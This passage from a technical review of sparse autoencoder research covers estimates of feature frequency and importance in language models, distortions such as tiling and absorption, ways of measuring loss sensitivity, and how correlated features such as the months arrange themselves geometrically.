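| Absorption | 10 | 5%, 3.3%, two at 2.5%, … 1% | −0.70 | 0.22 |
| Tiling with 20 latents | 29 | 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … 1%, twenty at 0.5% | −0.68 | 0.29 |
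| Two latents per dimension | 13 | Five at 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … 1% | −0.63 | 0.39 |

All four distortions make the curve shallower here because they affect the most frequent feature. If every feature split into the same number of equal parts, the slope would not change. The Gemma Scope slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 could therefore come from features with an exponent of 1, but only if the distortions were uneven and common enough to affect ranks 100 to 10,000.

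To test when SAEs tile, Michaud and colleagues trained them on artificial features shaped like hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. The training loss kept falling as they added latents, up to at least 10,000 for the higher-dimensional spheres. When they let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, so that the feature also varied in strength, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs behaved alike. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, which makes the last row of the table more likely than the one above it.

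Unlimited tiling could greatly reduce the number of features an SAE discovers. In a simulation with a frequency exponent of 1.5 and a single feature that rewards tiling, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. This outcome requires an exponent above 1, and the Gemma Scope slopes, read correctly, do not support an exponent that high.

Tiling should also produce many latents with almost parallel directions. Michaud and colleagues found few of these in the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined closely, each such neighbour was dead, meaning it did not fire once in more than 250 million tokens. This check could miss coarser tiling, since neighbours among 20 latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine similarity of only 0.95.

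### Agreement between SAEs

The best argument for trusting SAE estimates is that different SAEs partly agree. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that SAEs should agree in this way if activations are sparse sums of well-separated features. Under their assumptions, and with a suitable L0, an SAE with too few latents recovers the most frequent features, and a larger SAE adds rarer ones.

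They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, which doesn't look for sparsity, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. Some general features disappeared in larger SAEs and returned in still larger ones. In three hierarchies, including one of places and one of species, the SAEs recovered every level best at the two largest sizes. Intermediate dictionary sizes may therefore cause some splitting and absorption.

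Agreement between training runs can also indicate accuracy. Across Choi and colleagues' artificial datasets, agreement between runs correlated with true recovery at 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for coefficients. *Position* reports the same pattern for TopK SAEs on 16 features in eight dimensions. But Choi and colleagues' features fired independently. If features form a hierarchy, every run might absorb the same general features and so give the same wrong frequencies. In *SynthSAEBench*, most designs had almost identical scores across five runs, yet none had a mean F1 much above 0.88.

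Standard benchmarks don't make it easy to pick the most accurate SAE for a real model. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined a widely used suite and found that two of its measures could get worse as an SAE trained for longer. Only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished four variants of one design, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable test trained simple classifiers on a few latents for 113 datasets. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had used a test of this kind to support their estimate of about 200 active features, which makes that estimate more credible.

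### Attempts at correction

An ordinary SAE computes all its coefficients in one step. Choi and colleagues instead use sparse coding, then refit the size of the active coefficients without the sparsity penalty. They also discourage latents that are active together from having similar directions. This method recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 artificial datasets. On real vision and language models, it raised agreement between runs by 17.6% for directions and 35.9% for coefficients, compared with the average of six SAE designs.

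The better coefficients explain part of the gain. For an ordinary TopK SAE with 3,072 latents, solving for the coefficients again with the directions fixed raised their correlation with the true coefficients from 0.86 to 0.95. With 12,288 latents, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the directions were wrong.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, also argues for encoders that work in several steps, because one-step encoders may miss densely packed features. But *SynthSAEBench* shows that a more powerful encoder can fit the interference between features. As interference increased, matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one after another, explained more of the variance, but their latents matched the true features less well.

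*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) assigns target firing frequencies to groups of latents. This method recovered nearly all of 4,096 artificial features in 128 dimensions, with three active at a time, so each feature was active on about 0.07% of inputs. The highest target frequencies ranged from 0.01% to 0.1%. The method may help to find features, but it can't measure their frequencies independently, because the user has to set a range in advance.

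### How far to trust each estimate

From most to least trustworthy, the estimates rank as follows:

1. Features differ greatly in frequency, and SAEs tend to find the frequent ones first. Tests on artificial data, the matches between SAEs of different sizes and the coverage of named concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet all support this.
2. The exponent is about 1 at high ranks. This estimate comes from which concepts have a latent in Claude, so it doesn't depend on how accurately the latents fire. With a = 2, going from 1 million to 12 million live latents should have lowered the frequency threshold 144-fold instead of about 12-fold. The evidence covers one layer of one model and relies on the frequency of names.
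3. About 200 features are active in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. Two kinds of test agree on this number. Absorption and missing rare features would make it too low, while multi-dimensional features could make it too high. An error by a factor of two or three is plausible.
4. The exponent is between 0.57 and 1.20, according to firing counts. Modest distortions can change a slope by 0.3 or more, and words alone could produce a similar curve in a random network. These slopes can't rule out a steep true curve without the evidence from Claude.
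5. The L0 of a published SAE, which is a setting, and a low sparse-coding loss, which can occur without any learning, say least about learned features.

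## Measuring how much each feature matters to the loss

Firing frequencies count every occurrence of a feature equally, however much it matters to the loss. In the toy model, the experimenter sets each feature's importance I_i, which is the weight on its squared error. In a language model, researchers have to infer importance from how the loss responds to errors in the feature.

### Importance as curvature

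Suppose an error moves the activation h by a small amount δ along a feature's direction w, which has length 1. The loss changes by about

δ gᵀw + ½δ² wᵀHw

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the first-order term averages out, the expected rise in loss is

½E[δ² wᵀHw]

When the size of the error is unrelated to the curvature, this equals the mean squared error times ½E[wᵀHw], the counterpart of I_i.

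The first-order term averages out if the error has mean zero and is unrelated to the gradient. Interference from many independent features roughly meets these conditions once a bias has removed its average. The term also averages out for errors that all have the same sign if the model's predicted probabilities are accurate. The expected rise in loss is then the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the error. KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, is never negative and is zero when there is no error, so its slope at zero error is zero. For the probability of one particular answer, however, the first-order term usually dominates.

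Second-order importance is an old idea in network pruning. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) traces it to work by LeCun and colleagues in 1989 on which weights to delete, and notes that later methods replaced the second derivatives with Fisher information, which is easier to compute. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, applied the same approach to activations, using a matrix G for which

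KL ≈ ½δ² wᵀGw

Here wᵀGw is the variance, over the tokens the model might predict, of how fast each token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) changes along w. If a direction raises one token's logit by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, the KL divergence is about 0.00125 when that token has a probability of 50%, and 250 times smaller when it has a probability of 0.1%.

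The approximation is accurate for small errors. In 99 tests on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the median ratio of measured to predicted KL was 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. Picozzi also ran 303 ablations on Pythia-410M, each removing one of 57 SAE latents. The predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured ones. Activation strength alone had a rank correlation of 0.896 with the measured effects, so most of the differences in rank came from how strongly the latents fired rather than from how sensitive the output was to their directions.

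### Scale and frequency

A feature's importance is defined only once its units are fixed. Measuring a feature in units half as large doubles its values and its errors, so its importance must be a quarter as large to give the same loss. In the toy model, active values always lie between 0 and 1. For a language model, one could divide each feature's values by their root mean square when active. The feature's importance is then ½wᵀGw times the mean square of its original active values.

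That convention doesn't make the features equivalent to those in the toy model. A feature that is typically ten times as strong as another adds a hundred times as much squared interference to anything it overlaps, so the measurements also have to include feature strengths.

The usual measure of a latent's importance, the rise in loss when it is set to zero, also depends on how often the latent fires. Averaged over all tokens, this rise equals the firing probability times the mean effect when the latent is active. In the toy model the average is I_i p_i/3, which shows whether the feature is worth keeping but not whether it can share a direction.

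In this example, an important feature has I = 10 and is active on 10% of inputs. Two other features, A and B, are candidates to share its dimension, pointing in the opposite direction. All three features are independent, and the two-feature formulas give the losses.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1 | 0.1 |
| Firing probability | 1% | 10% |
| Loss from dropping it | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Loss from sharing | 0.0018 | 0.0168 |

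Averaging the effect of ablation over all inputs would give A and B the same score. But the network should let A share dimensions with the important feature and not represent B, because B would interfere with that feature ten times as often. Averaging over only the tokens where a latent is active would separate importance from frequency.

### Ablating latents

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on a middle layer of each of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They then zeroed individual latents and measured the rise in cross-entropy. The effects were very uneven. In GPT-2, removing a single latent could raise perplexity by 17%, or about 0.16 in cross-entropy.

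Many of the largest effects were artifacts of SAE training. In five of the models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

Delisle and Tan traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. These make one direction account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An SAE often reconstructs this direction from several latents that each point partly along it and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts cancel, but removing one latent breaks the cancellation. In the four models where they tested this, removing only the perpendicular part of a latent's contribution caused 88–100% of the damage caused by removing the whole latent. About 1% of the live latents were of this kind,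 and they had between 2 and 66 times their proportional share of the total importance.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 latents recurred in the affected models. The two Gemma models were mostly unaffected even without this change. An importance curve based on raw ablations could therefore be steepest among latents that would not recur in a second training run. The effect is milder further down the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, important latents were slightly more likely to recur than unimportant ones, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

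Ablation takes a lot of compute, but Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, proved that importance generally can't be estimated from activations alone. Two models can produce identical activations and outputs on all observed text and still respond differently to an intervention that moves the activation in a direction in which it never varies on that text. Gradients supply the missing information. In four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to activations.

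The gradients have to come from tokens where the feature fires. The mean first-order effect of ablating a latent is the mean change in its activation times the mean gradient, plus the covariance between the two. If a latent fires on 1% of tokens and the output is sensitive to it only there, the product of the means captures 1% of the effect and the covariance accounts for the other 99%. Averaging the curvature over all text could hide a rare feature's importance in the same way.

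Guo, Li and Chen studied the log-probability of a given answer, where the sign of an effect matters. Signed effects are a poor substitute for the toy model's importance, because a latent that raises the loss on half its tokens and lowers it by the same amount on the other half has a mean first-order effect of zero, even if the output is very sensitive to it.

### Sensitivity to errors

A feature's importance also has to be measured on tokens where the feature is absent. A rare feature receives most of its interference on those tokens, and a false reading there might do more or less harm than misreading the feature when it is present. The toy model uses the same I_i for both errors. Ablation can measure only the harm from misreading a feature that is present, because an inactive latent has nothing to remove.

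Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured the first kind. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, they added the directions of latents that were inactive in the passage and recorded the KL divergence over about 2 million tokens. All SAE directions had more effect than uniformly random ones. The result of a stricter comparison, against random directions with realistic covariance, depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect, so measured importance depends partly on a setting the researcher chose.

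The same experiments cast doubt on using squared error for larger errors. When Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation further along the direction of the SAE's reconstruction error, the KL divergence stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly in a straight line. Squared error with a fixed importance would give a curve that keeps getting steeper. An earlier Anthropic experiment on a four-layer transformer compared removing a latent's activation with doubling it. These errors are equal in size and opposite in sign, so a purely quadratic loss would rise equally for both, but removal had a much greater effect.

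Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that activation errors of the same size can differ by up to three orders of magnitude in their effect on the loss, depending on their direction. An error's size only weakly predicted its effect. The product of the error and the gradient predicted it better, particularly for small errors and in later layers. An ordinary SAE penalizes all errors of the same size equally, so it may use latents to represent parts of the activation that hardly affect the output.

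### Dictionaries trained on effects

In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. They compared three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Training objective | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss |
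|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

About half of the latents active in an ordinary SAE may represent things that matter little to the loss, in which case the active count E includes many features of low importance. But an SAE trained on predictions can also produce activations that the model never would and that happen to lead to the right output. The activations in later layers were indeed much further from the originals. The third SAE was trained to prevent this and still needed only about half as many active latents, which makes it more plausible that many latents in an ordinary SAE matter little. Lee and Heimersheim's finding counts against this: directions from SAEs trained only on predictions affected the output less than those from ordinary SAEs.

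Olmo and colleagues kept the usual reconstruction objective but used gradients to help choose which latents are active. On average, adding one of their latents to the activation raised the probability of its associated tokens over five times as much as adding one from an ordinary TopK SAE. The strongest latents of both kinds had about equal effects, but the ordinary SAE had more latents with almost no effect on their tokens, which lowered its average. Part of the low end of an importance curve could therefore come from the SAE's choice of latents rather than from unimportant features in the model.

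### Causal importance of parameters

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) divides up the model's weights instead of its activations, splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents. A subcomponent's causal importance on an input measures how far it can be shrunk without changing the output, from 0 if it can be removed completely to 1 if it can't be shrunk at all. A small network learns to predict these values, under a penalty that keeps them low. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including a toy model of superposition.

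*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use after training, and on average 205 of these had a causal importance above zero at a given position in the text. The average per layer ranged from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last. Keeping only those subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94.

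This supports the idea that only a small part of a model matters on any one input. It doesn't provide the toy model's I_i, because causal importance can't exceed 1. Two subcomponents can both score 1 even if losing one would raise the loss a hundred times as much as losing the other. The count of 205 also depends on the strength of the penalties, much as an SAE's L0 does, and one of these penalties favours subcomponents that are rarely needed. The remaining subcomponents aren't always dispensable, either. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to shrink them, the KL divergence reached 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160 steps.

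### Importance that depends on context

All of these measurements vary from token to token, but I_i is constant. A feature for repetition, for example, might matter a great deal in a comedy and very little in a tragedy. The blog post *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether this variation matters, using 20 independent features and 10 dimensions. On each input, either the first ten features or the last ten have zero importance.

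Features from opposite halves had no special tendency to share dimensions, even though they are never important together. The networks represented 16 to 18 features, and interference was as common within each half as between the halves. Networks trained with each feature's average importance looked much the same.

The reason is that the context was independent of the feature values, so the network could not tell which features mattered. The expected loss then separates into two factors:

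E[I_i(x_i − x_i′)²] = E[I_i] · E[(x_i − x_i′)²]

In this case a fixed I_i is exact. In real text, however, the words usually reveal the context, so a model could replace "repetition" with two narrower features, "repetition in a comedy" and "repetition in a tragedy", which never occur together. In the post's experiments, networks trained on features of this kind represented all 20, with no interference within either group, and the loss was lower. The post didn't test whether a network would learn to make this split itself. If language models do, importance helps determine what the features are, so one can't first list the features and then measure how much each one matters.

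A fixed I_i can also fail when features don't split. Two features that share a dimension as opposites cause errors only when both are active, so only their importance on those inputs affects the loss from interference. Suppose a feature has an average importance of 1 but only 0.1 whenever a particular partner is active. Its own share of the loss from interference is then a tenth of what its average suggests. Predicting which features share dimensions would therefore require an importance for each pair.

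Importance probably varies this much in language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that removing one latent from GPT-2 mainly changes a small part of the logits. On a scale where 100% means all logits change equally, latents scored 10–14% and single activation coordinates about 60%. A change in a logit matters only if its token is reasonably likely, so such a latent should be important in some contexts and nearly irrelevant in others.

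Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for parts of a model that are important throughout a task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the largest estimated effect on the answer. In the median case, only about 4% of these neurons were also selected in at least half of the other examples. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the figure was 78–89%, depending on which of two estimation methods they used. The result for neurons probably exaggerates how much importance varies, because a neuron that doesn't respond to an example gets a low score there, so the figure again mixes importance with frequency. The two methods also agreed poorly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.36 for heads and blocks.

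### How to measure an importance curve

No published study seems to give an importance curve for the features of a language model, but two published curves come close. For one of them, Peter and Søgaard ranked latents by mean squared activation and found slopes of −1.03 to −1.27, close to those they found for firing frequency. Mean squared activation is roughly the reconstruction error from dropping a latent. It isn't proportional to the resulting increase in the model's loss, because the output is more sensitive to some directions than others. It also depends on how often the latent fires, so it doesn't separate importance from frequency.

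Picozzi ranked directions by their effect on the output and found that the effect falls roughly as one over the rank, at least for ranks 2 to 80. This curve measures sensitivity, but only for perpendicular directions at the model's output in a single context. There can't be more of these directions than dimensions, so the curve can't cover the additional features that superposition concerns.

Existing methods would be enough to measure the missing curve:

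1. Train several SAEs on the same layer with the dominant direction taken out, and keep the latents that recur.
2. For each latent, collect tokens on which it is active. Raise and lower its activation by the same small amount, and average the two KL divergences between the original and changed predictions. Dividing by the squared size of the change gives the curvature.
3. Multiply the curvature by the latent's mean squared active value, so that latents of different strengths are comparable. Report the firing probability separately.
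4. Add the latent's direction on tokens where it is inactive, to measure the harm from false signals.
5. Repeat with larger changes to find out where squared error stops being a good description, and with other values of L0 to see whether the curve depends on the SAE.

Rare latents would limit how far the curve reaches, because finding 100 occurrences of a latent that fires once in a million tokens takes about 100 million tokens of text. Precision matters less. If rare features can share dimensions over as wide a range of importance as in the squaring model, a twofold error in importance would seldom change the prediction for a feature.

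## Which features occur together, and how real models arrange them

Whether two features can share dimensions depends on how often they are active together, as well as on each one's frequency and importance. Most toy analyses treat features as independent, so two features that are each active on 1% of inputs are active together on 0.01% of them. In real text, however, a passage that mentions Christmas is much more likely than other passages to mention December, so a model's features for the two are presumably active together more often than independence predicts.

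### An autoencoder for words

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues trained the ReLU output model on word occurrences in real text. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, removed common function words and kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. Each sample is a vector of 10,000 zeros and ones that marks which of these words occur in 20 consecutive records (lines or paragraphs). The network compresses this vector into m numbers and reconstructs it, with all words equally important. They used 1.6 million samples for training and another 180,000 for validation. As in the older toy models, the experimenters know every feature, but the frequencies and correlations now come from real text.

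Interference helps the network reconstruct many words. When the input contains only "Beatles", the network outputs almost nothing for that word. Across real samples, though, the output explains more than half of the word's variance, because related words supply the missing signal. In 81% of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the other words bring the output closer to the correct value of 1. When similar words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal. Similarly, "Christmas" gets an output of 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" raise it.

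The drawback is that the network interprets words poorly in unusual contexts. The validation scores may also be too favourable, because consecutive samples share 19 of their 20 records. Unless the split put each article entirely in one set, many validation samples nearly duplicate training samples.

### Why interference can help

Before the ReLU, the network's readout of feature i is

|W_i|² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

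The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference, which is only noise if the features are independent.

Correlated features allow another solution, which depends on their covariance matrix, the table of how much each pair of features varies together. Suppose this matrix has rank m or less, so that all the variation lies within m dimensions. Principal component analysis then rebuilds every input perfectly by projecting it onto those dimensions. Since the readout equals x_i, the interference must supply exactly what the signal term lacks (with values measured from their averages, which the bias restores):

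interference on feature i = (1 − |W_i|²) x_i

If 10,000 words fall into 1,000 groups of ten, and the words in each group always occur together, 1,000 dimensions are enough to represent them. Each word's direction has a squared length of 1/10, so an active word contributes a tenth of its own readout and the other nine words in its group contribute the rest.

Projecting the features onto m dimensions also needs much smaller weights. A network that reads each feature separately and filters the interference needs directions of about length 1, so for n features the squared lengths add up to about n. For the projection, they add up to m. With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 1,000. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours the projection.

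In the groups of ten, the network can't tell the words within a group apart. Elhage and colleagues had seen the same thing when pairs of features merged into their principal component. Real words mostly avoid this because each has its own pattern of correlations with thousands of others. But the covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so projecting it onto m dimensions loses whatever lies outside them. The ReLU and the bias then remove some of the resulting false signals, so the two mechanisms work together. Prieto and colleagues don't have a formula for when each dominates.

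### Effects of width and weight decay

Prieto and colleagues first trained a network on 12 artificial features that co-occur in a yearly cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as principal component analysis does. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. The same feature statistics can therefore produce circles or opposite pairs, depending on the network's width.

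Networks trained on real text changed in a similar way. At a width of 200, words with related meanings, such as sports or proper names, formed distinct clusters. The clusters were weaker at 800, but adding weight decay brought them back. Frequent groups of words spread out first as the width grew. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular, while the Roman numerals from I to X, which are rarer, still formed an ordered pattern. The original theory also predicts that frequent features get their own dimensions first.

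Even words that the network reconstructed badly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, lay in sensible clusters. The network had learned their topics but stored little about the individual words. This makes weak and strong superposition harder to distinguish. When features are independent, a short vector means that the network has dropped the feature, but a word with strong correlations may have a short vector and still be readable from its context.

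Prieto and colleagues tested how many words need the ReLU in a network with 800 dimensions. They counted a word as represented if a decoder scored at least 0.5 on it. A linear decoder did so for the 522 most frequent words, and only a nonlinear decoder did for another 4,073. Apparently neither decoder reached that score for the remaining 5,400 or so.

Prieto and colleagues describe the 522 words as being in "linear superposition", in which correlations make a linear readout possible. But their definition requires only that a word's direction overlap with at least one other, which is true of almost any learned direction. Since there are fewer of these words than the 800 dimensions, many may have a dimension nearly to themselves, as the theory for independent features predicts. The "Beatles" example is better evidence that correlations help. The larger count also fits the older theory, because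 almost nine in ten of the represented words need nonlinear filtering even though they are correlated.

These experiments show that a network of this type uses real correlations when it has them. They say less about language models, for several reasons:

- A language model's features include grammar, tone and facts, and their correlations may differ from those of words.
- A language model doesn't have to reconstruct its features, and it may ignore differences between words that lead to the same predictions.
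- The sample length affects the result. When Prieto and colleagues made the passages longer, a linear readout captured more of what the network had learned. Twenty records of text may contain much stronger correlations than the features active at one token.
- The encoder and decoder share the same weights, which is not generally true of a language model's layers.

Prieto and colleagues also trained a small transformer to list all the words that had appeared so far, and again found clusters and a circle of months. This task, too, rewards storing a bag of words, so a transformer trained to predict the next token might arrange its features differently.

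### Circles of months

Language models are known to arrange the months in a circle. In WikiText, January occurs more often with December and February than with August, and principal component analysis of the words for the 12 months gives a circle. The word autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions also learned directions for the months that form a circle. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the months, although no two of their directions were perpendicular.

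In an idealised circle of 12 month features, the overlap between two features is a sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. An active month adds a sixth to its own readout, adds about 0.14 to each neighbour's, and subtracts a sixth from the opposite month's. If all 12 are active, their contributions cancel. This explains why "December" helps the network to recognise "Christmas", while a passage that lists every month doesn't produce a false "Christmas".

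Evidence from language models also suggests that the statistics of text shape these circles. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) showed that how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that such a symmetry produces a circle in word embeddings (vectors learned from which words occur near each other), and their predictions matched the representations in large language models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. A hidden variable such as the time of year can explain this, because words for weather or festivals would still reflect it. Predicting the angle between two features may therefore require measuring how often each occurs with many other features, not only how often the two occur together. *Group-Invariant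 Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including one that arranges musical chords in a circle of fifths.

A network can also form a circle because its calculation requires one. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add whole numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so the inputs had no correlations. The numbers still formed circles. Another network, trained to give the direction from one American city to another, developed a map. Keeping only the map coordinates lowered its accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them lowered it to 22%. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use their circles when they add months, so those circles could come from correlations, from the calculation, or from both.

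The circular arrangement of months in language models contradicts the assumption that features are independent, but it is consistent with the toy model, which produces circles when its features have the right correlations. It is also weak evidence for superposition, because word embeddings and networks that do arithmetic can form circles without superposition.

### Do latents that fire together point the same way?

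For a language model, researchers have to use SAE latents in place of known features. Li, Michaud and colleagues did this in *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, using an SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 41. They ran 50,000 documents through the model in blocks of 256 tokens and counted two latents as co-occurring if both fired in the same block. They then grouped the latents once by co-occurrence and once by the angles between their directions.

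The two groupings agreed far more than expected by chance. With two groups, one contained latents for code and mathematics and the other contained latents for English text. With three groups, the English latents split into those for dialogue and short messages and those for scientific papers. The groupings matched best when co-occurrence was measured with the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. When Li and colleagues shuffled the labels, the real agreement was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled results. A classifier that predicted a latent's group from its direction beat a version given random directions by 74 standard deviations.

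These numbers rule out coincidence but don't measure how strong the relationship is, because with 16,000 latents even a weak relationship would produce large values. Interference also requires two features to be active on the same token, so co-occurrence within a block of 256 tokens measures shared topics instead.

The SAE itself may have produced part of the relationship. Its L0 of 41 is far below the 200 or more that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated for this layer, and an SAE with too low an L0 mixes correlated features in its latents. In one of their artificial tests, an L0 of 1.8 instead of the correct 2 was enough to mix a feature's direction into the latents for the features it occurred with. When they made the correlations negative, the mixed-in part became negative too. Such mixing would give latents that fire together similar directions even if the model's own features were perpendicular.

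Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, show that the design of the SAE matters as well. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Pythia-160M. For each pair of latents they calculated

(d_i · d_j) × E[z_i z_j]

where d_i is a latent's direction and z_i its activation. The second factor is large for latents that often fire strongly together on the same token.

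In the most restricted design Costa and Tolooshams tested, the encoder and decoder shared the same unit-length directions and the encoder had no bias. Latents that often fired strongly together had directions that were nearly perpendicular or pointed slightly away from each other. When the encoder had its own directions, as in most SAEs, many such latents pointed partly the same way, even though the activations were the same. Independent encoder directions allow an SAE to detect two latents separately even if their decoder directions overlap, so training does less to keep those decoder directions apart.

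The overlaps between latents are too large to ignore. The squared length of a reconstruction is the sum of contributions from each latent and each pair of latents. In SAEs with separate encoders, the positive and negative pair terms together amounted to 40–50% of the total, and 15–25% after partly cancelling. Lee and colleagues estimated the active count from vector length by assuming that the pair terms sum to almost zero, which is only roughly true here.

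Even a latent's direction is ambiguous in these SAEs. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a median angle of 24 to 50 degrees between a latent's encoder and decoder directions, depending on the SAE family. In the toy model, the angle is zero. A study that measures angles between latents must therefore choose between the two directions, and Costa and Tolooshams' results suggest the choice can change the answer.

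Co-occurrence depends on the dictionary's size and on the text. Clarke's *SAE Latent Co-occurrence* found groups of latents in GPT-2 small that fire together and jointly describe something, such as the position within a web address. The groups became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs, so some of the correlation in small dictionaries may come from latents that are too coarse. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found correlations between latents with unrelated meanings. In a collection of online comments, for example, latents for offensive language tended to occur in the same texts as latents for race, gender and religion. Such correlations can differ between collections, and only those in the model's training text could have shaped its features.

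Co-occurrence is also hard to count when latents are rare. With 40 of 16,384 latents active, the average pair fires together on about one token in 170,000, whatever the correlations are. Mutual exclusion is especially hard to detect. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens but never together, their phi coefficient is about −0.01, compared with 0 for independent latents. The toy model predicts opposite directions for mutually exclusive features, but their firing data looks almost the same as that of rare independent features. The difference has little effect on the loss, because rare independent features also rarely fire together.

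Co-occurrence therefore predicts which broad region of the activation space a latent's direction lies in, but nobody has shown that it predicts individual angles between a model's features. A useful control would be to train the same SAE on artificial activations built from features with realistic co-occurrence but random directions. Any link between latents firing together and pointing in similar directions would then come from the SAE.

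### Predicted and observed shapes

The toy models are best known for their polygons and solids, but researchers who look at language models mostly find clusters of related features. Unequal and correlated features could explain this difference, but clean shapes can be missing even when features are identical and independent. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), toy networks with such features formed pentagons when each feature was active on 25% of inputs. At 0.1%, there was no clean geometry, although the overlaps between features never exceeded a certain size. Since most features of a language model are probably rare, the absence of polygons is not evidence against the theory.

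Olah and colleagues studied a toy network with two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never occurred together. Overlaps between the sets varied more than those within a set and included very large negative values. Opposite pairs also appear in language models, among the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied. These pairs are compatible with the theory but don't test it well, because a dense pair may also be a single feature that changes sign.

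If latents form clusters, their nearest neighbours should also be closer than those of random directions. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between nearest neighbours is about 0.08. Michaud and colleagues found much higher similarities for Gemma Scope latents in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. This is evidence against independent features that spread out as far as possible, though splitting one feature into several similar latents would also produce high similarities.

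On a larger scale, Li and colleagues found that the directions in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b are spread unevenly across dimensions. Their variance along the k-th principal component fell roughly as k^(−0.47) over the first 100 components. In layers 0 and 24, the exponents were about −0.24 and −0.25. If layer 12's slope held for all 2,304 dimensions, the average squared overlap between two directions would be about twice that of evenly spread directions. This would be a modest departure from the average of 1/m in the formula for strong superposition. If the factor of two were the same at every width, it would not change how fast the loss falls as width increases.

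The shapes found in language models so far contradict the assumptions that features are independent and equally frequent, but not the toy model's explanation of superposition. They also give the theory little support, because a version that allows any correlations can accommodate clusters, circles and opposite pairs. A stricter test would first count how often particular features occur together, then predict their arrangement from those counts, as Karkada and colleagues did for the months.

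### Which features get their own neurons

The theory also predicts that important and common features get their own dimensions. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for such features among the neurons of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It trained classifiers to detect a given property of the text from only a few neurons. In early layers, properties such as two-word expressions were spread over combinations of neurons that also responded to other things. In middle layers, some properties of the wider context, such as the text being in French, seemed to have dedicated neurons. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature.

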